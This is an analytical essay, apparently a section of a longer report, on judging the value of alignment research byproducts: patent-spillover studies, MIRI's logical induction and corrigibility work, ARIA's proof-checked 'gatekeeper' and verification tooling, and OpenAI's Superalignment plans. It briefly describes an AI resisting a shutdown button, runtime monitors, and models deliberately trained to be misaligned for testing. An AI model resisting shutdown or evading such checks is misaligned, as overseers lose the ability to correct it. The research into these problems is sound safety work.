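In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) estimated that response for the same department's grants to small firms. Some states automatically add money to these grants and others don't, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the projects. In an earlier version of the study, which the National Academies describe, they compared technologies that had received the same federal money but different amounts of state money. They found the relevant patents by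 matching the wording of the department's funding announcements with that of patent abstracts, so a patent could count even if its owner had never cited the grant. In the published study, for every patent that grant recipients produced, others who benefited from spillovers produced three more. Sixty percent of these spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants had targeted.

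The earlier version, whose figures cover only the United States, also found displacement. For each patent by a grant recipient, firms elsewhere in the same state produced 1.2 to 2.8 more, depending on how closely the patents had to match the grant's subject. Firms in other states produced 0.6 to 0.8 fewer, perhaps because they lost ground to subsidised competitors. Counting only the patents from the recipients' own states would have overstated the gain.

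An additional patent also cost more when the match had to be close, at $2.3 million compared with about $0.3 million when loosely related patents counted. The higher figure is the better comparison for a funder who wants safer AI and not just more inventions.

### What patents miss

Even in medicine, patent counts miss a lot of what research produces. Azoulay and colleagues point out that their estimate leaves out research that changes how doctors practise or how people look after themselves. Their count of patents that directly cite NIH-funded papers also misses ideas exchanged at conferences and NIH-trained scientists whom companies later hire, though the wider count of related patents may catch some of these effects. Citations can also overstate a paper's influence on an invention, because firms cite papers partly for legal reasons.

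Many patents are also worth little. Each additional $10 million in NIH funding led to only about 0.08 more patents for drugs in advanced trials or already approved. The economists roughly estimated that each dollar of funding leads to $2.34 in drug sales, but they declined to give a rate of return because it would suggest too much confidence.

Patent counts are also a poor measure of timing. Suppose a grant brought an invention forward from 2004 to 2001. A count that runs to 2012 includes the patent with or without the grant, so it misses the three-year speed-up. If the invention would otherwise have come in 2013, the grant appears in the same count to have produced an extra patent, when it only brought the invention forward.

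### Why these methods do not carry over to alignment

Azoulay and colleagues had 14,085 combinations of disease, science and year, and their windfall estimate was still barely distinguishable from zero. Alignment has only a handful of moonshots. Their founders or funders chose them by judgment, not by a cutoff on a ranked list, and their outputs are mostly papers, code and ideas that nobody patents. The windfall method can work for a single enormous programme, as in Kantor and Whalley's study of the space race, but only when the money is spread across many places or industries that researchers can compare.

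The NIH study measures what an extra $10 million does inside a large, established system, whereas defenders of an alignment moonshot usually make a claim about the whole programme, that a concept or field would not exist without it.

Mohsin argues that no specific discovery has a true control group. She adds that because knowledge spreads, working out what would have happened without a piece of research means considering the whole world, not just one place.

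Researchers could still match the text of a programme's early plans with later papers and code, as Myers and Lanahan did with patents, to find influence that citations miss. This would show where to look for effects but would not provide a comparison group. Training courses and small grants with many applicants could provide one, because a funder can track the people who just missed selection. Mohsin notes that government agencies rarely do this, although it is feasible. An alignment funder could start by keeping a list of the applicants it narrowly rejects, but with a few dozen applicants a year, it would need many years to detect anything except a very large effect.

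Programme cancellations also create natural experiments, according to Mohsin. But what happened after OpenAI's Superalignment team ended doesn't show what would have happened if the team had never existed, because its researchers took their ideas with them.

### Weaker evidence

A funder has only indirect evidence, and the most informative kind is independent discovery. If another group produced the same result nine months later without having seen the first, the programme brought it forward by nine months at most. If no other group produced it, that is much weaker evidence that the result was unique, because other groups have little reason to finish their own versions once a result is public.

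Forecasts help if somebody wrote them down before the result and gave a date, such as "by the end of next year", because "soon" is too vague for the speed-up calculation. A forecast is more believable when it goes against the forecaster's interest, as when the leader of a programme predicts that others will do part of the programme's work.

Other funders' plans, such as published calls for proposals or approved budgets, suggest who would have stepped in and when. Plans often slip, so relying on them understates what the programme added. Another funder may also have dropped its plan because the programme existed, and anyone looking only at current plans would then think the area was neglected when that funder had been willing to support it.

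Citation trails are the easiest evidence to collect and also to overrate, because they show that people used a byproduct but not that they couldn't have managed without it. Azoulay and colleagues built their wider count of patents for this reason. Interviews asking users what they would have done otherwise are a useful supplement, especially if someone outside the programme conducts them.

These sources will usually give a range of months. Suppose a second team released an equivalent of the 10-unit tool nine months after the programme did. If the team worked independently, the programme added 1.5 units, an additionality of 15%. If the team relied on the programme's published work, the next-best evidence might be another funder's plan to build the tool 18 months after the programme did. The programme then added 3 units, or 30%. In the worked example, the moonshot with a 2% chance of success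 needed an additionality of 41% to match the ordinary project. If all its byproducts were like this tool, the moonshot would have had to bring them forward by about 25 months.

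## Logical induction and the agent foundations programme

In its 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI said that it avoided questions that universities and companies were well placed to answer, and concentrated on the biggest gaps in the theory of how an intelligent system should reason. If it chose well, the byproducts of its agent foundations programme should mostly be work that nobody else would have done. People who worked at MIRI disagree about whether those byproducts have done much for AI alignment.

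### Why MIRI wanted a theory of reasoning

According to the appeal, MIRI thought that only a small share of all possible designs for an AI smarter than humans would be "alignable", meaning that their makers could bring them into line with human intentions at all. It wanted the first smarter-than-human systems to come from that share, but considered this unlikely unless researchers had a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reasoned and how the reasoning served the intended goal. It doubted that the machine learning of the time could provide that understanding.

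MIRI's researchers worked mainly on reasoning and planning, and much less on which goals to give an AI. They hoped their theory would inspire new techniques that engineers could understand better than existing ones.

MIRI's researchers started from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. No one can build AIXI, and its definition places the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas a real AI runs on a computer inside that world. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, set what he called a very ambitious benchmark of a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020, meaning an equally complete theory for an agent that is part of its environment and can't compute everything. In 2016 MIRI had seven technical research staff and a budget of about $1.75 million to work towards it.

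MIRI did not meet the benchmark. The programme began in 2013 and produced its best-known result, logical induction, in September 2016. The following year MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, and by the end of 2020 its leaders judged that this research had largely failed. Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. MIRI turned to policy in 2024, partly because alignment research was slow and partly because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. It later closed the agent foundations team and now describes alignment research as a fairly small part of its activities.

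### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical induction concerns a kind of uncertainty that probability theory handles badly, in which a person can find the answer by calculating, without learning anything new about the world. For example, someone can calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but has to look at a coin to find out how it landed.

The trouble comes from a basic rule of probability, which is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The rule doesn't allow for a reasoner who knows the axioms but hasn't done the calculation. Any real AI will not have worked out most of the consequences of what it knows, including what its own programs will do.

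Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace the problem of how to reason about claims not yet proved back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Philosophers and mathematicians had since listed things a good reasoner ought to do, such as noticing patterns among these claims and avoiding certainty without proof. But it was not clear what would count as a solution. At MIRI, Scott Garrabrant was trying to combine two abilities that the team had achieved separately: recognising patterns in what is provable, and recognising statistical patterns such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. The simple algorithms for the two turned out to be incompatible, and his attempts to get both abilities at once led to logical induction.

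### Beliefs as market prices

In this setting, a slow process adds to a list of proven theorems each day. On day n, for example, the list might hold every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner tries to predict what will be proven, and each day it assigns probabilities to a finite number of mathematical sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities a reasoner assigns to sentences as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at these prices.

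The traders on the other side of the market are computer programs. A trader takes the prices up to the current day and outputs what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change.

The whole construction depends on the smoothness rule. Consider a sentence stating that its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders profit by buying it. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and they profit by selling it. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would therefore profit at any price. If its orders have to change gradually, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

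A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then, which is the most it could have lost. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1. By day 100 the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing.

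The definition measures a trader's possible gains and losses under every assignment of true and false that simple logic hasn't yet ruled out, so a trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose mathematicians prove that at least one of two claims is true, although neither has a proof of its own. Ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. A reasoner that kept offering those prices would lose money without limit.

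The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that meets it. The criterion weakens the requirement in an older argument for ordinary probability theory, which says that a rational person's beliefs should never let any bookmaker, even one who knows all of mathematics, design a set of bets that the person is certain to lose money on. Logical induction requires safety only from bookmakers who can compute their bets in a reasonable time.

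### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner can meet this standard, even though there are infinitely many traders to guard against. They did so by describing an algorithm with three parts.

The first part scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a fixed budget of b dollars.

The second part combines all the traders into one, the "trading firm". The firm works from a numbered list that contains every efficient trader. It copies the orders of trader k with budget b at a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the first trader with a $1 budget gets a weight of one quarter and later ones get less. On day n only the first n traders take part, which keeps the calculation finite. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while the losses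 from all the other traders could not exceed $2 in total.

The third part, the "market maker", sees the firm's strategy before setting the day's prices. It searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The price of a share moves up if the firm would buy it and down if the firm would sell it. Because the firm's orders change smoothly as prices change, there must be a set of prices where this adjustment stops. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit.

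The algorithm only approximates those prices, so the firm can still gain up to 2^(−n) dollars on day n: 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and less than $1 in total. The firm therefore never exploits the market, so no efficient trader does either.

### A distant digit of π

The claims "the Ackermann(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are easy to state, but the reasoner has to assign probabilities to nearly all of them long before anyone could check. The Ackermann function grows so fast that, although the first three claims concern only the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits on its usual definition, the fourth concerns a digit whose position is too large to write out in full.

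Suppose a logical inductor keeps charging 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit is a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader can sell a share in each claim for 15 cents and pay out 10 cents on average, earning 5 cents per claim indefinitely. The trader has to limit the number of unsettled bets it holds so that a run of 7s can't ruin it. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader would profit by buying. Only prices that approach 10 cents prevent these profits, so a logical inductor's probability approaches 10% as n grows.

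This holds only if the digits are hard to predict. If some efficient method could pick out positions where 7s were more common, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect that pattern. The 10% price for any particular digit also lasts only until the proof source settles the claim, after which it goes to $1 or $0.

### What the theorems guarantee

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them: a computer can carry out the method, and no efficient trader can exploit it. The other ten follow from those two. This is the most impressive part of the result because it suggests that the non-exploitation criterion captures something general about good reasoning.

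Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property being proved failed. For instance, if a sentence's probability, which is also its price, kept swinging between a low and a high value, a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high. Since no trader can get rich this way, the probability must settle. Similar arguments show that the final probabilities are consistent with one another, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0.

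An inductor also learns patterns before it has the proofs. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), gives the example of a mathematician such as Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. If an efficient program can list the conjectures, the inductor eventually learns to give the nth conjecture a high probability by day n, even if proving it would take thousands of times longer.

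Other theorems concern the inductor's beliefs about itself. It estimates its current probabilities accurately and trusts its future probabilities more than its current ones. For the sentence "this sentence's price is below 50 cents", the price settles extremely close to 50 cents and fluctuates in a way that no efficient program can predict. Self-trust mattered to MIRI because an AI that changes or extends its own reasoning needs some basis for relying on the result, and Gödel's theorems limit what such a system can prove about itself.

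### Why nobody can run it

Garrabrant and colleagues described their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To set each day's prices, the market maker tries possible price lists one by one until it finds a good enough one, testing each list against every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. Forty sentences have about a trillion combinations, and each extra sentence doubles the number. The firm also adds a new trader every day.

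Faster hardware or a cleverer search would help with that but leave a deeper problem. The theorems guarantee that an inductor will get things right eventually, but no program can calculate in general how long that will take. If one could, it could also determine whether any sentence had a proof by waiting that long and checking the price, which would be close to $1 for a provable sentence and stay below some lower level for an unprovable one. Mathematicians have shown that no program can determine this for every sentence. So a user of a logical inductor would not know in general when to start believing it.

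The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about based on what matters, and it makes no decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later research agenda, adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do and no useful estimates of how much computing a task needs. Both would matter for predicting how a dangerous AI might behave.

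The result therefore solved one part of MIRI's problem by giving a precise, achievable standard for beliefs about mathematics when computing power is limited. It left open how such a reasoner should act, how it should think about the consequences of choices it won't make, and how to give it goals that people would endorse. MIRI had set out to find understandable reasoning, but in their 2017 paper Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way an inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

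MIRI hoped in 2016 that these gaps would close. It expected new work on decision theory and game theory and was cautiously optimistic about alignment. One idea concerned AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. If a chess player makes a losing move, the AI shouldn't conclude that the player wanted to lose. It could avoid this mistake by modelling the player as someone who knows the rules but can't work out all their consequences, and logical induction offered an idealised version of such a model. The idea is sensible, but a programmer can also represent human error much more simply, for example by assuming that people sometimes choose badly.

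### Who has used it

The use of logical induction is easiest to trace in theoretical work. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a paper on prediction markets for claims that may never be settled, calls it "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature", which is a small field, and discusses it as the closest related framework.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses a gap that logical induction left, the question of how agents with limited computing power should act. It considers agents that face one decision after another, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Each agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follow those that yield the promised rewards. The theory also describes which strategies such agents can settle on when they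 play one another. The paper is directly linked to the programme through Abram Demski, who joined MIRI's full-time research staff in 2016.

There is no well-known case of a developer using logical induction to build, train or check a working AI system, and the algorithm's running time makes one unlikely. *ARCHES* suggests that a better theory of bounded rationality could predict the outcomes of some machine learning experiments, removing the need to run them. Such predictions would depend on the limits and estimates that the existing theory lacks.

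MIRI's defenders can answer that impractical theories sometimes become useful later. When MIRI announced logical induction, it compared the work to that of Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. MIRI credited his theory with inspiring ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models and work well in practice, and suggested that logical induction might lead to similar methods. Ten years is a short time in pure mathematics, so the lack of applications so far doesn't rule this out.

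### Corrigibility, embedded agency and decision theory

Corrigibility, another of the programme's main ideas, began as a mathematical problem about an AI with a shutdown button. MIRI's researchers looked for a way to specify the AI's goals so that it would shut down safely when someone pressed the button, would not try to prevent or cause the press, and would pass the same behaviour on to any system it built. They analysed several candidates and found none satisfactory. People who train language models now use the word for a model's willingness to accept correction, usually without the original mathematics. The work's main byproducts are a name and a clear statement of the problem, both of which have been directly useful to alignment.

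Embedded agency is MIRI's name for the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out those difficulties, including how to reason with beliefs whose consequences the agent hasn't worked out. It calls logical induction, the programme's best result, "an early attempt" at a theory of ideal prediction that includes mathematical uncertainty. Such a modest description, three years after the result was published, is a fair sign of how much MIRI's researchers thought was still missing. The paper is valuable mostly because it organises the questions.

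Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, concerns agents whose behaviour others can predict. Under the theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function it computes, wherever else that function appears. Suppose two identical programs play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. They should cooperate, according to the theory, because both will give the same answer. To apply the theory, an agent has to work out what would follow if a fixed function returned something it doesn't return. Logical induction was supposed to help with such questions but did not settle them. The theory has mostly interested philosophers and people close to MIRI. It might matter for alignment if copies of the same AI have to deal with one another, but so far it has contributed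 to decision theory.

### A failure or a slam dunk

Jessica Taylor, who wrote *Logical Induction* with four co-authors, later called the agent foundations agenda "unambiguously a failed project". She counted the paper as progress, but thought the team had come nowhere near completing the theory it wanted, let alone building a safe AI. She had considered failure likely since about 2017, when MIRI became more secretive. She saw at least two possible explanations. Either the starting ideas were mostly right but having a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists finish them was the wrong approach, or the ideas were wrong and the work needed a different philosophy.

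A MIRI employee, answering questions from potential donors, described the same team's work as "a slam dunk at the time" because the team had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee cautioned that this was a personal opinion. The praise wasn't indiscriminate, since the employee also said that another MIRI project, a research push in 2020 and 2021, had produced essentially nothing. But someone speaking for an organisation that is asking for money has an obvious reason to remember its research fondly, and the employee named no system that the ideas had made safer.

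The two accounts are largely compatible. Taylor judged the programme against its goal, while the employee judged it by its output and influence. Both could agree that it was a good bet beforehand, since a project can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. They mainly disagree about how much the influence is worth, and neither account offers a way to measure it.

Outsiders have mostly been asked the narrower question of whether the research was any good. Under MIRI's 2016 appeal, a commenter who had read Open Philanthropy's critical review of MIRI's earlier papers doubted that the organisation justified a turnover of about $2 million a year, and noted that the excitement about logical induction on mathematics blogs came from people already close to MIRI. One such post, *logical uncertainty and logical induction* (2016), did treat the questions behind the paper as fundamental to mathematics.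 The commenter then bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds about whether Open Philanthropy's next review would judge the research more favourably, and later conceded the bet. So informed opinion of the research's quality seems to have improved. But Dewey's low credence in 2017 rested largely on doubt about whether the work would apply to real systems, which better mathematics doesn't remove.

### What the value was for

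Logical induction probably scores well on additionality. People had discussed the problem for more than sixty years, and Demski's 2012 algorithm was consistent only in the limit and could not reliably predict which statements would be proved. No company had a commercial reason to work on it. The direct-purchase test is not very informative here, as with any new concept. MIRI's budgets for 2014 to 2016 total about $4.4 million, which also paid for all its other work in those years.

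So far, logical induction has contributed mostly to mathematics and philosophy. It clarified what it means to hold reasonable beliefs about unproved claims, a question that is interesting apart from AI. A funder who values knowledge for its own sake could call that money well spent, but the work is worth much less to one who wants safer AI. For that funder, its value lies in the chance that someone will turn the theory into a usable method and in the lesson that a good theory of belief leaves most of the alignment problem untouched. Corrigibility has probably done more for alignment, even though its mathematics is less substantial and the original problem remained unsolved.

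If MIRI's own forecast is right, logical induction has even less value for alignment, though its mathematical value is unaffected. MIRI changed course because it expected dangerous AI to arrive before this research could mature. The same deadline would apply to the byproducts, so a method derived from logical induction in twenty years would come too late to help. Anyone who defends the research by pointing out that Solomonoff's theory also took a long time to become useful is therefore assuming longer timelines than MIRI's leaders do.

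## Verification tools from the Safeguarded AI programme

MIRI's theories will help alignment only if somebody turns them into a working method, and nobody knows when that might happen. ARIA planned its Safeguarded AI programme around software that people could use by the end of 2027. The value of software is easier to judge than the value of a theory, but companies and, increasingly, AI systems are more likely to build software without a funder's help.

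### The gatekeeper

In the original plan, a gatekeeper would let a very capable AI system run a power grid only if there was a mathematical proof that the risk stayed below an agreed limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, divides such a scheme into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

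In one specification that Dalrymple gave as an example, the AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming a person who would have come to no harm if it had done nothing. Human experts would write the world model and the specification with help from AI assistants, and other people would audit both. A more powerful AI, perhaps far more capable than any human, would then search for a proof that a particular controller stayed within the limit. A small program would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

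In one variant, before the controller takes each action, a verifier checks whether a simpler backup controller could still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't show this in time, the backup takes over. People would not need to understand how the main controller makes decisions, because it could never act without a proven way back to safety.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection. "Scaffolding" would produce a language for world models and specifications, along with the proof checker, because critics doubted that anyone could formally define safety in the real world. "Machine learning" would train AI systems to write the models and find the proofs, because critics thought AI with safety guarantees would never be competitive. "Applications" would get an organisation to use the result, because critics expected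 the economy to adopt ordinary AI instead.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning, just under a third of the programme's budget, and a single nonprofit would do all of that work. Before choosing the nonprofit, ARIA offered a total of £1 million to as many as five small teams to write full proposals. The scaffolding would be open source, but the nonprofit would have to work under strict security because someone could use its methods to do harm.

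The most ambitious hope was that if scientists around the world came to agree that the approach was feasible, countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theory model, the parties could keep to such an agreement provided that the approach made humanity safe enough from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could.

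### What a machine-checked proof delivers

Suppose an AI system controls a building's heating by sending the boiler a target temperature. A short program between them replaces any target above 80°C with 80°C and passes on all others unchanged. The specification is that the boiler never receives a target above 80°C.

A tester could try a million requests and still miss a problem. If the program stores each request as a 64-bit number, there are about 18 quintillion possible requests, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

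The proof has two cases. If the request is above 80, the program sends 80, which meets the specification. If the request is 80 or less, the program sends the request itself, which also meets it. These cases cover every possible request, so the specification always holds.

In a formal language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from a fixed rule of logic, and a proof checker confirms each one. An untrusted AI can write the proof, because the checker will reject it if any step is wrong. This makes the gatekeeper possible in principle, since people have to trust only a small checker and not the powerful AI that searches for proofs.

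Proofs about real software are far longer. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, about 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI is reducing the effort this work takes. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which language models had to write a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, but only 44% in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. The models received the specifications ready-made, so the benchmark did not test whether AI could work out what a program should do.

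### What the proof leaves out

A proof is only as good as its specification. A program that always sets the boiler's target to zero also meets the specification above, but the building freezes. Someone has to notice this and add a requirement that requests of 80 or less go through unchanged. If the installer misread the manual and the pipes are safe only up to 70°C, the pipes can still burst even though the proof is valid.

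The world model can be wrong too. The boiler heats the water until its sensor shows the target temperature. Suppose the pipes are safe up to 85°C and, in the world model, the sensor reads more than 5°C too low on at most one day in 20,000. With the target capped at 80°C, the water then exceeds 85°C on at most one day in 20,000. If the agreed limit is one day in 10,000, the gatekeeper admits the AI. But if old sensors read that low on one day in 2,000, the real risk is five times the limit, although every step of the proof is correct. To catch such errors, Dalrymple planned monitors that would compare incoming data with the world model and flag any mismatch.

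The problem is smaller for software than for boilers, because a program's behaviour depends mostly on rules that people wrote. But a compiler can introduce faults into verified source code, and processors have faults of their own. Attackers can also get in by deceiving an employee or tampering with a supplier. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on such methods account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs about code would not prevent most of that cost.

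### The change of plan

Bids for the £18 million were due on 1 October 2025. In an ARIA interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the competition. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no winner. He had not realised he could stop the competition so late until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

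ARIA also dropped the second round of its applications work, in which two to four teams would have built products for physical systems by the end of 2027. The first round continued. It funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team is working on AI that coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators have not adopted such AI because it lacks safety guarantees. Another Oxford team is using PRISM, a set of tools for checking probabilistic models, to verify AI that manages business processes.

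When Ammann moved the £18 million into tooling in May 2026, she also chose cybersecurity as the first area for testing the tools. With an international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Dalrymple had already suggested a first target, a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires but now use the internet. He preferred software partly because it produces results faster, and he had come to expect AI to change society sooner than he thought when he designed the programme.

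### What exists in late 2026

The programme has mostly produced mathematics so far. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed by August 2026. Several use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to combine models of different kinds. Others develop certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that show a system with random behaviour will stay within its specification. Certificates are hard to find but easy to check.

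Together, these projects are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Under ARIA's 2025 schedule, the theorists would deliver it in September 2026, and software teams would finish building on it about a year later. Ammann compares the most ambitious form of the goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. She also wants a proof store designed for AI agents, where many can work on different parts of a proof at once and nothing enters as a theorem until the checker has accepted it.

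ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit, and names no outside organisation that relies on it. An applications project led by HASH, a start-up, has the clearest contact with users. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with industrial partners. The interviews and models may prove useful, but they fall well short of an AI system that runs a supply chain under a proven limit on risk.

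The new money has gone to cybersecurity. ARIA's call of May 2026 offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build software and prove its key security properties, and one independent "red team", which tries to break it. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review. The red team is included because software can be proven to meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification is incomplete.

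ARIA is now funding eight projects, one more than the call's maximum of seven. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight awards of the advertised size would use up roughly the whole £20 million, yet ARIA was still inviting bids from blue teams in November, so it has probably made some smaller awards or added money. It planned to start the first projects on 1 September, so by early December none could have completed more than one cycle, and it is too soon to tell whether the software holds up.

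### How much would have come anyway

Events since November 2025 have supported Dalrymple's forecast that AI companies would soon develop many of the capabilities anyway, at least for proof search. In late 2026, DeepMind used its AlphaProof Code system to prove important security properties of the Signal encrypted messaging protocol, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica report. The project took four weeks. When the researchers ran the system on older versions with known faults, it found the faults.

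Those four weeks understate the work involved, because the Signal Foundation had already verified parts of the code and people reviewed the key stages. The proofs also cover only parts of the protocol. Still, a company did this for free as a research project and published the specification and proof for others to use.

Other companies are moving in the same direction. *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief security officer was promoting AWS Greenlight, which uses mathematical proofs to verify how AI agents behave. That is close to the gatekeeper's original purpose. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an AI model, many with Lean proofs, which outside mathematicians have not verified. A proof checker can confirm the Lean proofs, but a person still has to check that each formal statement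 means what the manuscript claims.

These examples provide little evidence about the other half of Dalrymple's plan, which was to use AI to write trustworthy models of physical systems. So his forecast looks right about finding proofs but has not yet been confirmed for world models.

Before ARIA existed, DARPA, the American defence research agency, had shown that verified software can resist skilled attackers. Its HACMS programme put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew, and those components withstood sustained attacks by red teams. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. HACMS relied on earlier work on seL4, one of its components, whose verification was published in 2009.

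ARIA therefore didn't originate the idea or provide the first proof that it works, but it can claim to be making verification cheaper and extending it to larger systems. Companies are now doing this too, so the programme probably adds most where they have little reason to invest, such as in languages for systems that mix software, physical processes and uncertainty, or in a firewall for a water utility.

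This suggests that the turn to cybersecurity made the tools more likely to find users but lowered their additionality. Suppose that companies would have matched the toolkit's code-verification features six months later, so that only 10% of their value is additional, as in the earlier speed-up example, while 80% of the value of the features for modelling physical systems is additional. If code verification makes up 70% of the toolkit's total value, 31% of that total is additional. If the new focus raises code verification's share to 90%, the additional part falls to 17%, and the total value has to grow by about four-fifths for the programme to add as much as before. It could well do so, because far more people need secure code than need a certified model of a power grid.

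These percentages are invented, but they show why ARIA's estimate of the stakes doesn't settle the matter. ARIA values a robust solution to cyber defence at a trillion pounds a year or more, which is the value of solving the whole problem, whoever solves it.

### A partial payoff or a smaller goal

ARIA presents the change as a better way to pursue the same goal, and its programme page describes the core mission, a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, as unchanged. There is a good case for this view. The proof language and checker were one of the three original areas, and Dalrymple had written in advance that success in any one of them would be valuable. He also stopped the competition before spending the £18 million on work he expected others to do anyway, which is what a funder should want from a programme director. A later gatekeeper would need a language for world models and a fast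 checker, so finishing them is progress toward the original goal.

On the other reading, the programme has replaced its original goal with a smaller one. It first planned to control what a powerful AI could do in the physical world and to persuade other countries to accept the same limits. A verified firewall protects its owner against attackers, including AI systems and people who use them, but it doesn't limit what a powerful AI does elsewhere. Ammann now measures success within the programme's lifetime by whether AI-assisted proofs work on important systems, and expects other people to produce the most consequential applications after it ends.

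The second reading fits the programme as a whole better, because ARIA gave up both the physical demonstrations and the political route that were supposed to make AI safe. The first reading is fair for the toolkit. The eight security projects fall between the two. Those that confine AI agents come closest to the original gatekeeper, while software that protects Android phones is a useful byproduct. A funder should credit the toolkit toward the original goal only in proportion to the chance that somebody will use it to build a gatekeeper, and count its effect on cybersecurity separately.

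Both kinds of value depend on someone maintaining the software. Under the 2025 schedule, the software teams were to finish in August or September 2027 and hand the code over for maintenance to the nonprofit that won the £18 million. That nonprofit will not exist, and the programme ends a few months after the code is due. Ammann says she is still trying to work out how the open-source tools will be maintained, documented and governed. Unless ARIA finds another maintainer, the languages and proofs could soon stop matching the software they were written to check.

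## Methods left by Superalignment and ambitious interpretability

A method needs less upkeep than software, because anyone with a clear description can rebuild it. OpenAI's Superalignment team left two methods that other researchers have taken up. One, the sparse autoencoder, also became a favourite tool of ambitious interpretability. In 2025, researchers who had worked on sparse autoencoders compared them with much simpler methods, so there is better evidence about their value than about the value of most byproducts of alignment research.

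### What the Superalignment team had time to do

OpenAI planned to build its automated alignment researcher in three stages. The team would first find a way to train a model on tasks too hard for people to judge, partly by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. It would then automate the search for problems in the model's behaviour and internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques detected them.

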